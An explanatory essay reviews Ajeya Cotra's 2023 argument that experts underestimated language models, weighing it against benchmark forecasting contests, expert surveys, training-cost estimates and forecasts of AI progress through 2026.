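# Ajeya Cotra's "Language models surprised us" and the record of AI forecasts

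## What did Cotra's 2023 post argue?

In "Language models surprised us", published on the blog Planned Obsolescence on 29 August 2023, Ajeya Cotra argued that experts had underestimated large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Cotra concluded that the progress of 2022 and 2023 had surprised machine-learning researchers, superforecasters (generalist forecasters with strong records, mostly on geopolitical questions) and most other people, and that many experts would soon be surprised again.

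In 2023, Cotra was a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. According to Redwood Research's profile *Ajeya Cotra*, she had earlier worked on estimating when someone might develop transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She has since joined METR, which evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*, she assesses the risk of losing control of advanced AI. She started the blog Planned Obsolescence with the journalist Kelsey Piper, who also co-drafted the post. When they launched it, they explained that much of their thinking was unwritten or buried in long technical reports, and that they wanted a broader audience for it.

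### The two benchmarks

Much of the post is about scores on two benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of objectively graded problems that researchers use to compare AI models.

MMLU, the older of the two, mainly tests knowledge. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, assembled 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine, many of them from practice papers for real exams. Random guessing scores 25%, and crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. The 89.8% figure for experts is an estimate. The researchers used the accuracy of test-takers at the 95th percentile of the underlying exams, and made an educated guess where they had no data. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, which Cotra rounds to 44% and uses as a starting point. The best result in the paper was 48.9%,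 from a smaller model with extra training on question answering.

The MATH benchmark tests problem-solving with 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics contests. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). A model has to produce the answer itself, and a program checks whether it matches the correct one. The best model they tested answered 6.9% of the problems correctly. Asking models to write out their working before answering made them less accurate.

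The researchers also estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters (its adjustable numbers) to reach 40%. GPT-3 has 1.75 × 10^11. Their scores roughly reproduce the estimate. Accuracy rose from 5.4% for the smallest version of GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) to 6.9% for the largest (1.5 billion), or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, gaining the remaining 33 points would take about 26 more tenfold increases, bringing the total to about 10^35 parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues called this impractical and concluded that strong results would need new algorithms. They gave no date, and their conclusion was conditional on the trend continuing. Cotra tentatively reads them as implying that good performance would take a while.

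The difficulty of MATH for people is less certain than the post suggests. Cotra writes that most college-educated adults would get well under half the problems right. The MATH paper's human data come from six university students, who each had an hour to do 20 problems by hand. The lowest scorer, who disliked mathematics, got 8 right. The others got between 13 and 18, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad lost marks only through arithmetic errors. Matthew Barnett downloaded the problems and, in a November 2023 reply to the post, said that many, perhaps most, were simple plug-and-chug exercises and that the time limit might explain the students' scores. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, hold that standard school methods will not solve most of the problems directly. This disagreement affects how impressive a high score on MATH should seem, but not how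 wrong the forecasts were.

### How a forecast can turn out wrong

A careful forecaster of a benchmark score assigns probabilities to the possible scores, which together form a forecast distribution. If the actual score falls at the 95th percentile of that distribution, the forecaster had given a 95% chance to a lower score.

One such result proves little, because one outcome in twenty will land above that mark even if the forecaster's probabilities are exactly right. An outcome to which the forecaster gave almost no chance, or a long run of outcomes on the same side, is stronger evidence of error. A run is weaker evidence when the misses share a cause than when they are independent. For example, MATH and MMLU scores both depend on general progress in language models, so a forecaster who misjudges that progress will miss on both.

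### The evidence Cotra assembled

Cotra starts with a forecasting contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor and co-author of the MMLU and MATH papers, ran in mid-2021. The forecasters, whom Cotra calls superforecasters, expected the best models of June 2022 to score 57% on MMLU and about 13% on MATH. The actual scores were 68% and 50%. Cotra discloses in footnotes that Open Philanthropy paid for the contest and had also funded Steinhardt and the organisation that Dan Hendrycks, first author of both papers, went on to run. A fairly small circle therefore built the tests, ran the contest and interpreted the outcome, but the funding is no reason to doubt the numbers, since the forecasts were made before the results.

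Cotra then turns from benchmarks to milestones that people care about more directly, such as writing a high-school history essay. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts had surveyed machine-learning experts about these in 2016 and again in mid-2022. Cotra judges the 2016 answers reasonably well calibrated, though language tasks arrived earlier than expected and progress in games and robotics came later. She considers the 2022 answers worse because ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached some milestones within months that the experts had expected to take years.

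Researchers seldom put predictions on record, so Cotra also cites what some of them said afterwards. The best known of them is Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. She quotes him as saying that he had once expected it to be "hundreds of years before anything even remotely like a human mind" appeared, and that the accelerating progress had caught him and many others completely off guard.

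The quotation comes from a podcast interview that Amy Jo Kim published as *Doug Hofstadter*, and it fits the post's argument less exactly when read in the full transcript. Hofstadter says he expected the goal to be very distant because the computers he knew around 1960 were rigid, and that he began to doubt this perhaps 20 years before the interview. In the passage that Cotra shortened, he lists the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov and the programs that beat leading Go players before he comes to translation and poetry. He was surprised, but his surprise had built up over decades and across several kinds of AI, whereas the post is about language models in 2022 and 2023. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, published in June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, he called the achievements of neural networks astonishing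 but denied that the networks were conscious. That essay is about consciousness and contains no forecast of AI ability that could be checked.

Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI, is a closer match. He told a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 that the "giant leap" made by ChatGPT and similar systems had surprised him and many other people, according to the transcript in the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he explains that the scientific method behind the new systems was not revolutionary, but he had not expected how much ability would come from combining it with very large amounts of data and computing power. Two years earlier, the MATH researchers had judged a similar possibility impractical for their own benchmark.

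Cotra does not name the other researchers she cites. She writes that, as a grantmaker, she had heard many machine-learning academics say similar things in private over the previous year. Many of them singled out GPT-4's programming and reasoning, which surprised them even after they had seen the free version of ChatGPT.

All this is weak evidence about a whole profession. Researchers who had expected GPT-4 had no change of mind to report, so the people who spoke up were disproportionately the surprised ones, and nobody counted the rest. People also reconstruct their old expectations from memory. The academics who talk to a funder worried about advanced AI may not be typical of their field, and the post gives no names, numbers or exact words for readers to check. Bengio was urging senators to regulate quickly, and a sudden leap in AI helped his case. But neither he nor Hofstadter had an obvious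 reason to invent a mistake of his own. Their statements are decent evidence that both men were surprised, and they suggest which abilities were hard to foresee. Readers have to go back to the contest and the surveys to see how common the error was.

### The next surprise

Cotra concluded that experts had underestimated language models, a claim about the past that dated forecasts can settle. She qualified it by adding that researchers had begun to get better at predicting benchmark results. In mid-2022, Steinhardt made new predictions for July 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both fairly near the middle.

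Cotra expected many experts to be surprised again soon because she thought spending on training, the process that sets a model's parameters, would grow faster than forecasters expected. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Both groups forecast that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost no more than about $180 million, while Cotra thought the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. A bigger budget buys more computing power for training, and she expected the increase to bring another leap in ability like that of the previous 18 months.

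This is how researchers could be getting better at forecasting and still be surprised. They may judge correctly what a given amount of computing will achieve, yet underestimate progress because companies buy far more computing than expected. The argument assumes that companies would spend the money and that the spending would buy new abilities at something like the earlier rate. The tournament figures are relevant only to the first assumption. Six weeks later, Planned Obsolescence published a follow-up that described another source of progress, the "schlep" of turning language models into usable systems, and predicted rapid improvement there too.

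Cotra also asked machine-learning researchers to register forecasts of what systems built on language models would be able to do over the next couple of years, both on benchmarks and in the real world, because badly underestimating near-term progress could be very risky. Apart from Steinhardt's, she and Piper had found no advance predictions by machine-learning researchers to compare with those from the 2021 contest.

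Cotra's own predictions in the post go no further than 2025. She gives no date for transformative AI and does not discuss timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some advanced level, such as doing nearly all human work. To conclude from her predictions that transformative AI will come sooner than experts think, a reader would need an argument that the post does not contain. Bengio made a similar inference in the Senate. Right after describing his surprise, he told the senators that he had revised his estimate of when human-level AI will arrive. In writing, he gives his old estimate as between a few decades and a century and his new one as between a few years and a couple of decades.

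### First replies on the Forum

Early commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum were most struck by the tournament's spending forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, wrote on 30 August that it boggled his mind. Greg Colbourn replied that it reminded him of how expert opinion can be conservative and fail to appreciate rapid exponential growth. Ian Turner thought that experts also find it hard to adopt a new paradigm, and pointed out that they consistently overestimate in transportation. If experts are slow to change their minds, they may therefore overestimate or underestimate, depending on which way the trend has turned.

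Lukas Finnveden found in the tournament's report that the experts initially forecast much higher training costs than the superforecasters did. After discussion, the experts lowered their forecasts, and the superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount. Participants who favoured low figures had argued, among other things, that costs had been stable at around $10 million for some years and that a shortage of data would keep models small. Kokotajlo took this as evidence of groupthink among superforecasters, who in his experience seemed to defer to each other a lot. He found that understandable, given how well they usually perform. But the experts shifted more, towards the superforecasters. They may have deferred to people with better forecasting records or found the arguments for low costs convincing, and the size of the shift doesn't show which.

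Two other readers responded to Cotra's request. One asked where researchers should register their forecasts, but nobody in the thread answered. Wei Dai doubted that anyone knew how to predict what language models would do in the real world, since people have no good explicit understanding of many cognitive abilities. His only suggestions were to look for forecasters whose past predictions showed good intuition and to make more use of prediction markets.

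## Did the evidence show that experts underestimated language models?

The most precise evidence in Cotra's post comes from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt set up in 2021. He ran it on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters win money for accurate probabilities, and entries were open from August through September. Forecasters predicted the best score that any model would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

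| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Contest mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying small pictures altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both language results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges they thought 90% likely to contain the answer. On MATH, the forecasters had expected scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so the actual score came about three years early. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), a talk at a workshop on AI and mathematics, Steinhardt described progress as much faster than predicted.

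The two vision results were much closer to the forecasts. Progress was slightly faster than expected on video recognition and slower than expected on robustness to altered pictures. Cotra mentions these questions only in a footnote, without the results. That is reasonable in a post about language models, but it means readers don't learn that the same people, forecasting in the same weeks, did not underestimate progress in every area of AI.

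### How the MATH score jumped

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started with PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters that scored 8.8% on MATH. They trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematical notation, which raised the score to 33.6%. Having the model write 64 solutions to each problem and taking the most common final answer raised it to 50.3%. Voting helps because correct solutions share a final answer, while wrong ones tend to differ. Minerva also wrote out its reasoning step by step, prompted by four worked examples.

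The creators of MATH were right that size alone would not bring a good score. Going from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters raised plain PaLM's score from 1.5% to 8.8%, still below the Hypermind forecast. The smallest Minerva, with about 8 billion parameters, scored 14.1% without voting and 25.4% with it. Writing out the working had not helped the weaker models of 2021, and the forecasters did not foresee how much a few fairly simple methods would add when combined with a large model.

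Steinhardt says Google released the result on the day the question resolved, while Cotra dates the paper to the day before. Until then, the best published score was still the original 6.9%. If the contest had closed a week earlier, the official result would have been lower than the forecast, and the forecasters would have seemed slightly too optimistic.

That would have been misleading, because the published record had fallen behind what existing models could do. When Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest publicly available language model, it scored 19.1%. Cotra writes that the forecasters had thought any score above 20% extremely unlikely. Their later forecasts would have been wrong even with an earlier closing date, since they expected 21% for mid-2023 and the score was 69.6%.

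### Was the contest a fair test?

Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution could be, so forecasters could not always express how uncertain they were. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result if he could have drawn any distribution he wanted. He had not reached the limit on MATH, and he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. The limit may therefore explain part of the MMLU miss, but little of the MATH miss. According to *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland finished near the middle of the 2022 round, 70th of 146, even though he and the crowd both missed badly on two questions.

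The forecasters may also have lacked knowledge or effort. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool covering all four years, which Steinhardt calculated was about $20 per participant per question. He later wrote that these particular forecasters did not seem very good at AI questions, or weren't trying hard enough.

Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group he chose for its track record and interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. The group used software that put no limits on the shape of the distribution. The 2022 score of 50.3% was at around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026, so Samotsvety gave a higher score four years later only about a one-in-four chance. Steinhardt infers that 50.3% would have been much further into the tail of a forecast for 2022. This is good evidence that better-paid and better-informed people would have been surprised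 too, though it comes from one small group.

A commenter on Steinhardt's results made a different criticism, that the forecast was too confident. Researchers had tried very few models on MATH by 2021, and first scores on a new benchmark can rise quickly. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The commenter thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was easy to say afterwards. On this view, 13% may still have been a sensible central guess.

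The MATH and MMLU misses also share a cause. The methods that raised Minerva's MATH score also raised its score on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, from PaLM's 58.7% to 75.0%. The contest is strong evidence that its forecasters were overconfident about language models in 2021, but because the misses are related, they amount to little more than one observation.

### Who was surprised?

Cotra calls the Hypermind entrants superforecasters. When Steinhardt called Lifland one, Lifland objected that he wasn't one in the official sense, but added that some people now use the word for anyone with a good general record. Hypermind's forecasters were a mixed group, and Steinhardt invited readers of his blog to join them. Their failure does not show that people with the best forecasting records would have done as badly.

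There are no comparable forecasts from machine-learning researchers, so Steinhardt's view that the median researcher would have done worse than the Hypermind crowd is an inference. In 2021 he was surprised that the crowd expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and he doubted that even the top of his own range would have gone that high. He also thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. His students agreed, some more emphatically than he did. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

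This evidence reasonably suggests that many researchers expected slow progress. It does not show how wrong the typical researcher was, and Steinhardt himself became more hopeful about expert forecasts a year later.

### The second round

In July 2022, shortly after Minerva came out, Steinhardt published his own probability distributions for the best MATH and MMLU scores by June 2023. The best MATH score by then was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 trained further on mathematics, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, from GPT-4 itself. These results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions.

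He had also published his reasoning. For MATH, he listed ways the score might rise, such as better voting methods, more training data and better step-by-step prompting, and guessed how much each would add. He later judged that he had identified most of the right causes but had forgotten that larger models would also have more general training data. So he had some understanding of where the gains would come from, which makes luck a less likely explanation for his two good results.

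The users of Metaculus, a forecasting site that combines its members' predictions, did slightly better than Steinhardt. The Hypermind crowd did worse, although its forecasts closed a month later. Its distribution for MATH was narrow and contained the result, but the MMLU result was again far above almost everything the forecasters had considered possible. Steinhardt had warned in July that Hypermind's median of 72.5% looked too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models should give about 74%.

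Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, roughly level, followed by the AI experts in the XPT tournament, the superforecasters in the same tournament and the Hypermind crowd. The ranking is tentative because it rests on two questions and Steinhardt was scoring his own forecasts. The XPT participants had not made forecasts for 2023, so he compared their predictions for 2024 with a newer forecast from Metaculus. Selection may also have favored the experts, because those who choose to publish forecasts may be more likely to be right.

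Still, experts did fairly well in the second round, when they wrote down probabilities and had a small incentive to be correct. Steinhardt had based his low opinion of researchers' foresight on hallway conversations. By 2022, the size of the error depended heavily on who was asked and how.

### What did AI researchers expect?

The only large set of advance predictions by researchers that Cotra had came from surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them responded in May and June 2016. The survey asked about 32 milestones, but each respondent saw only some of them, so 42 people answered the question about a history essay. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the survey and received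 738 responses, a rate of 17%, between 12 June and 3 August 2022.

The respondents were experts in AI, but not necessarily in language models. Many worked on other things, such as computer vision or robotics. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the median answers from the two surveys with the year in which he and other judges thought that AI had reached each milestone. These are some of them:

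| Milestone | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | Judged met |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Open-ended factual questions, better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Winning at the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beating the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not when Alexander wrote |

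The 2016 group forecast well. Alexander counted six milestones that the experts had expected too early and six that they had expected too late. In a separate assessment for AI Impacts in March 2023, Levermore (2023) judged that ten milestones had been reached, when the experts' probabilities implied about nine. He calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the forecasts. This score is the average squared difference between each probability and what happened, so lower is better. Making every forecast 1.2 times later would have worsened the score to 0.25, and making every forecast 1.2 times sooner would have worsened it to 0.24. Levermore also agreed with Cotra about which areas had moved faster or more slowly than expected.

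Alexander found nine milestones in the 2022 survey that AI had reached earlier than the median forecast, and none that it had reached on time or late. ChatGPT, which came out within months of the survey, was the first to reach five of the nine. The respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suggests that the experts' forecasts got worse between 2016 and 2022 because many of them were saying that moderately hard tasks were five to ten years away, whatever the year, rather than really forecasting a date. That answer turned out well in 2016 and badly in 2022, when AI was about to manage such tasks. The figures partly support him. The median forecast moved by three years between the surveys, whereas it would not have moved if the experts had kept to the same dates and would have moved by six years if they had kept to the same distance. The good result of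 2016 may therefore have been partly luck, and it is not safe evidence that researchers once understood the pace of progress and then lost track of it.

### How much depends on the wording?

Cotra gives two examples of milestones that ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached soon after the 2022 survey: writing a history essay, and answering open-ended factual questions better than an expert. She shortens both descriptions, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives in full. The essay has to earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. The system has to answer any easily searchable question better than an expert with internet access, "having found the answers on the internet".

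ChatGPT could not search the web when it was released, and it often made up facts, so a strict judge could deny that it met the second milestone in 2022. Alexander and Levermore both counted that milestone as met, but they differ on the essay milestone. Levermore, writing after ChatGPT's release but two weeks before GPT-4's, judged that AI had not yet met it, while Alexander dates it to 2023. Alexander's tables are also slightly inconsistent. He marks transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video as achieved when he assesses the 2016 forecasts, but not when he assesses the 2022 forecasts.

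The respondents may also have read the milestones strictly. They forecast the poker milestone for 2027, eight years after the program Pluribus had beaten leading professionals, and the simple Python programs milestone for 2025, four years after Alexander's date. Perhaps they did not know that AI could already do these tasks, or assumed that nobody would ask if it could. But they may have had harder tasks in mind than the judges did, and then some of their apparent error on the ChatGPT milestones would come from a different interpretation of the milestones.

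Another part of the survey's wording makes the experts look worse. The survey counted a task as feasible once a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 within a year of the survey. If either model met a milestone, that milestone already counted as feasible when the experts answered, and the correct answer was zero years.

The way the question was asked also affected the forecasts. The researchers asked some respondents for the year by which a milestone had a 50% chance of being met, and others for the chance that it would be met by a given year. In 2016, the first group's median answer for a song good enough for the US Top 40 was ten years, but the second group's median chance of one within ten years was only 27.5%. Alexander and Levermore both use the first kind of answer, which puts the essay-writing milestone in 2023. Grace and colleagues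 combined the two kinds and got 2026. By that published figure, the forecast that Alexander praises as exactly right was about three years late.

The 2022 forecasts were still not good. Even if GPT-4 was the first model to write the essay, it did so about two years before the median forecast date. Cotra is right that the experts underestimated language models, but by how much depends on how strictly one reads a few short descriptions.

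### The forecasts that were too high

A month before Cotra's post, Open Philanthropy, where she worked, published a broader test that she does not cite. It had commissioned a Metaculus tournament with 111 questions about AI progress, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked where each result fell in the forecast distribution. Taken together, the results were spread evenly from the lowest percentiles to the highest, as we would expect if the forecasts were not systematically too high or too low.

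The balance disappeared when Prieto separated the questions by type. The forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, which fits Cotra's argument, but they had overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, although that difference was small enough to be chance. Their overestimates were often large, with results below their 10th percentile.

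In the same tournament, the same group of forecasters underestimated the models and overestimated some related outcomes. This makes it hard to generalize from Cotra's finding to a rule that people underestimate AI. Prieto suggests that attention and practical impact may not have kept up with benchmark scores.

He also doubts that some of the questions had much to do with AI. One measure of computing power covered the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives another example, a Metaculus question about the share of US economic output that software and information services will contribute at the end of 2030. A forecaster could get that wrong for many reasons unrelated to language models.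 Most of the questions Prieto analysed also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after them, so the overestimates are poor evidence about the boom that followed.

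## How have forecasts of AI progress fared since 2023?

Most of the forecasts described so far were for dates before or at the start of the boom that followed ChatGPT. The XPT, the 2022 tournament that Cotra cited for its spending forecasts, covers later dates. Its participants worked from June to October, finishing a month before ChatGPT came out. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, argued in teams and wrote down their reasons. The organisers rewarded accuracy and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

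By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (September 2025) gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI achieved. The domain experts are people forecasting in their own field.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
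| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. The experts may have come closer because specialists are usually more optimistic than generalists, which happened to help in AI, rather than because they knew more about AI. Specialists were also more optimistic on two climate questions, where it made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and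 the experts 0.60 million.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Simple rules do well on such questions. The result is weak evidence about forecasts of AI benchmarks, where assuming no change would have been very inaccurate.

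### Did a training run pass $1 billion?

Cotra's clearest prediction was that the largest training run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. The XPT organisers had asked how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, including unreleased models. Hadshar reports median forecasts of $35 million from superforecasters, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, and $60 million from experts, in a companion analysis. The samples were small, with about 30 superforecasters and at most 21 experts, only five or six of whom specialised in AI.

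People with low forecasts mostly multiplied the cost of recent models by a modest factor. They pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, and one suggested that researchers' recent spending had merely been showing off. People with high forecasts started from what a large company could afford. The experts lowered their forecasts after discussion, which made them less accurate on this question.

Cotra had reasoned from company budgets since 2020, when she first forecast a billion-dollar training run by 2025 in a report on transformative AI. Spending would have to double about every six months to reach that level. She became slightly less confident in August 2022, after technology shares fell, but by the time of the post she again thought such a run was probable.

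Companies rarely publish the cost of a training run, so outsiders estimate it from the number of chips, how long they ran and the price of renting them. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained between May and September 2024, the research group Epoch AI assumes 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of these ranges give a cost of $400 million to $500 million. The three highest values give about $1.2 billion, but all three are unlikely to have been that high. For Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, Epoch AI estimates 246 million chip-hours at about $2 each, or $490 million. This estimate depends on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI warns are often vague.

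Later evidence suggests the same. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) guessed in February 2026 that no leading company had yet done a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5's, though they were very unsure. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows that the record cost in Epoch's database was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026. However, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2024 that developers were likely to spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. This was his expectation for the industry, and he did not report the cost of any particular model.

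Cotra was right about the direction but probably wrong about the date, though a secret training run could still prove her right. If the estimates are sound, her forecast was too high by a factor of about two in 2025, while the XPT superforecasters' was too low by a factor of more than ten in 2024. The tournament's forecasts for 2030, about $100 million to $180 million, were already far too low by 2025. Epoch AI projected from the trend in costs that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which would make Cotra's date about two years too early.

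Whether OpenAI passed $1 billion on time depends on which costs one counts. The estimates above cover the final training run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final runs of all its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and other research. Someone who counted the whole cost of developing a model might well say that OpenAI passed $1 billion on time, but Cotra wrote about the largest run.

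The distinction also affects Cotra's argument that bigger training runs would bring another leap in ability. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, while its projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Spending grew, as Cotra expected, but less of it went into a single very large run.

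### Forecasters who expected fast progress

The XPT's superforecasters had little reason to follow AI closely. The 421 people who took the AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 were very different. Most of them found it through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, usually of five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI published the results:

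| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
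| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

This group forecast benchmark scores much more accurately than the XPT's participants had, although over a shorter period. Its medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, but the FrontierMath median makes the group look slightly more accurate than it was. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median of the answers given before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median of those given afterward was about 10 points too high. Pooling them produced a median close to the actual result.

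Respondents' worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench. Many did not extend the existing trend, and some thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would suggest their models were good at cyberattacks. By contrast, respondents expected scores on SWE-Bench Verified, where OpenAI's o3 had already reached 71.7%, to climb quickly towards the limit of what the benchmark allowed. A score close to its ceiling is harder to underestimate by much, so a survey with many nearly solved benchmarks will tend to make forecasters look less cautious.

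The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, even though these respondents were unusually optimistic about AI. Part of the error arose because the organisers used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 as the starting figure. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting point, but it grew nearly fivefold. Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought were 80% likely to contain the answer. Only 58% of these ranges contained the actual revenue, compared with 87% for SWE-Bench Verified.

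Respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that models could give non-experts much help. They did better on cybersecurity and on models acting autonomously, giving 60% and 65% chances to increases that also happened. But they expected the public to worry about AI more than it did. People preoccupied with a technology may overestimate how much others think about it, even while they underestimate what customers will pay for it.

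### Forecasts for 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. In its survey of April and May 2026, panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it completes 80% of the time. The longest published horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

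Those forecasts imply a doubling roughly every seven or eight months. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. As with MATH in 2022, the published results had fallen behind the best existing model, so forecasters who extrapolated from them started too low. The superforecasters, previously the more cautious group, expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

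In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own as a LEAP panelist, with events up to October 2026. He had expected a best score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, also well above the average, but AI reached 53% a year before that. The panel's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by July it was $100 billion.

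The choice of forecasters mattered a great deal for FrontierMath. The AI Digest's respondents had predicted 40% for December 2025. Todd had more information when he joined LEAP in August 2025, yet most panelists still predicted less than 32% for a date a year after the AI Digest survey's. Forecasters therefore appear to have judged progress almost perfectly in the first survey but barely anticipated it in the second.

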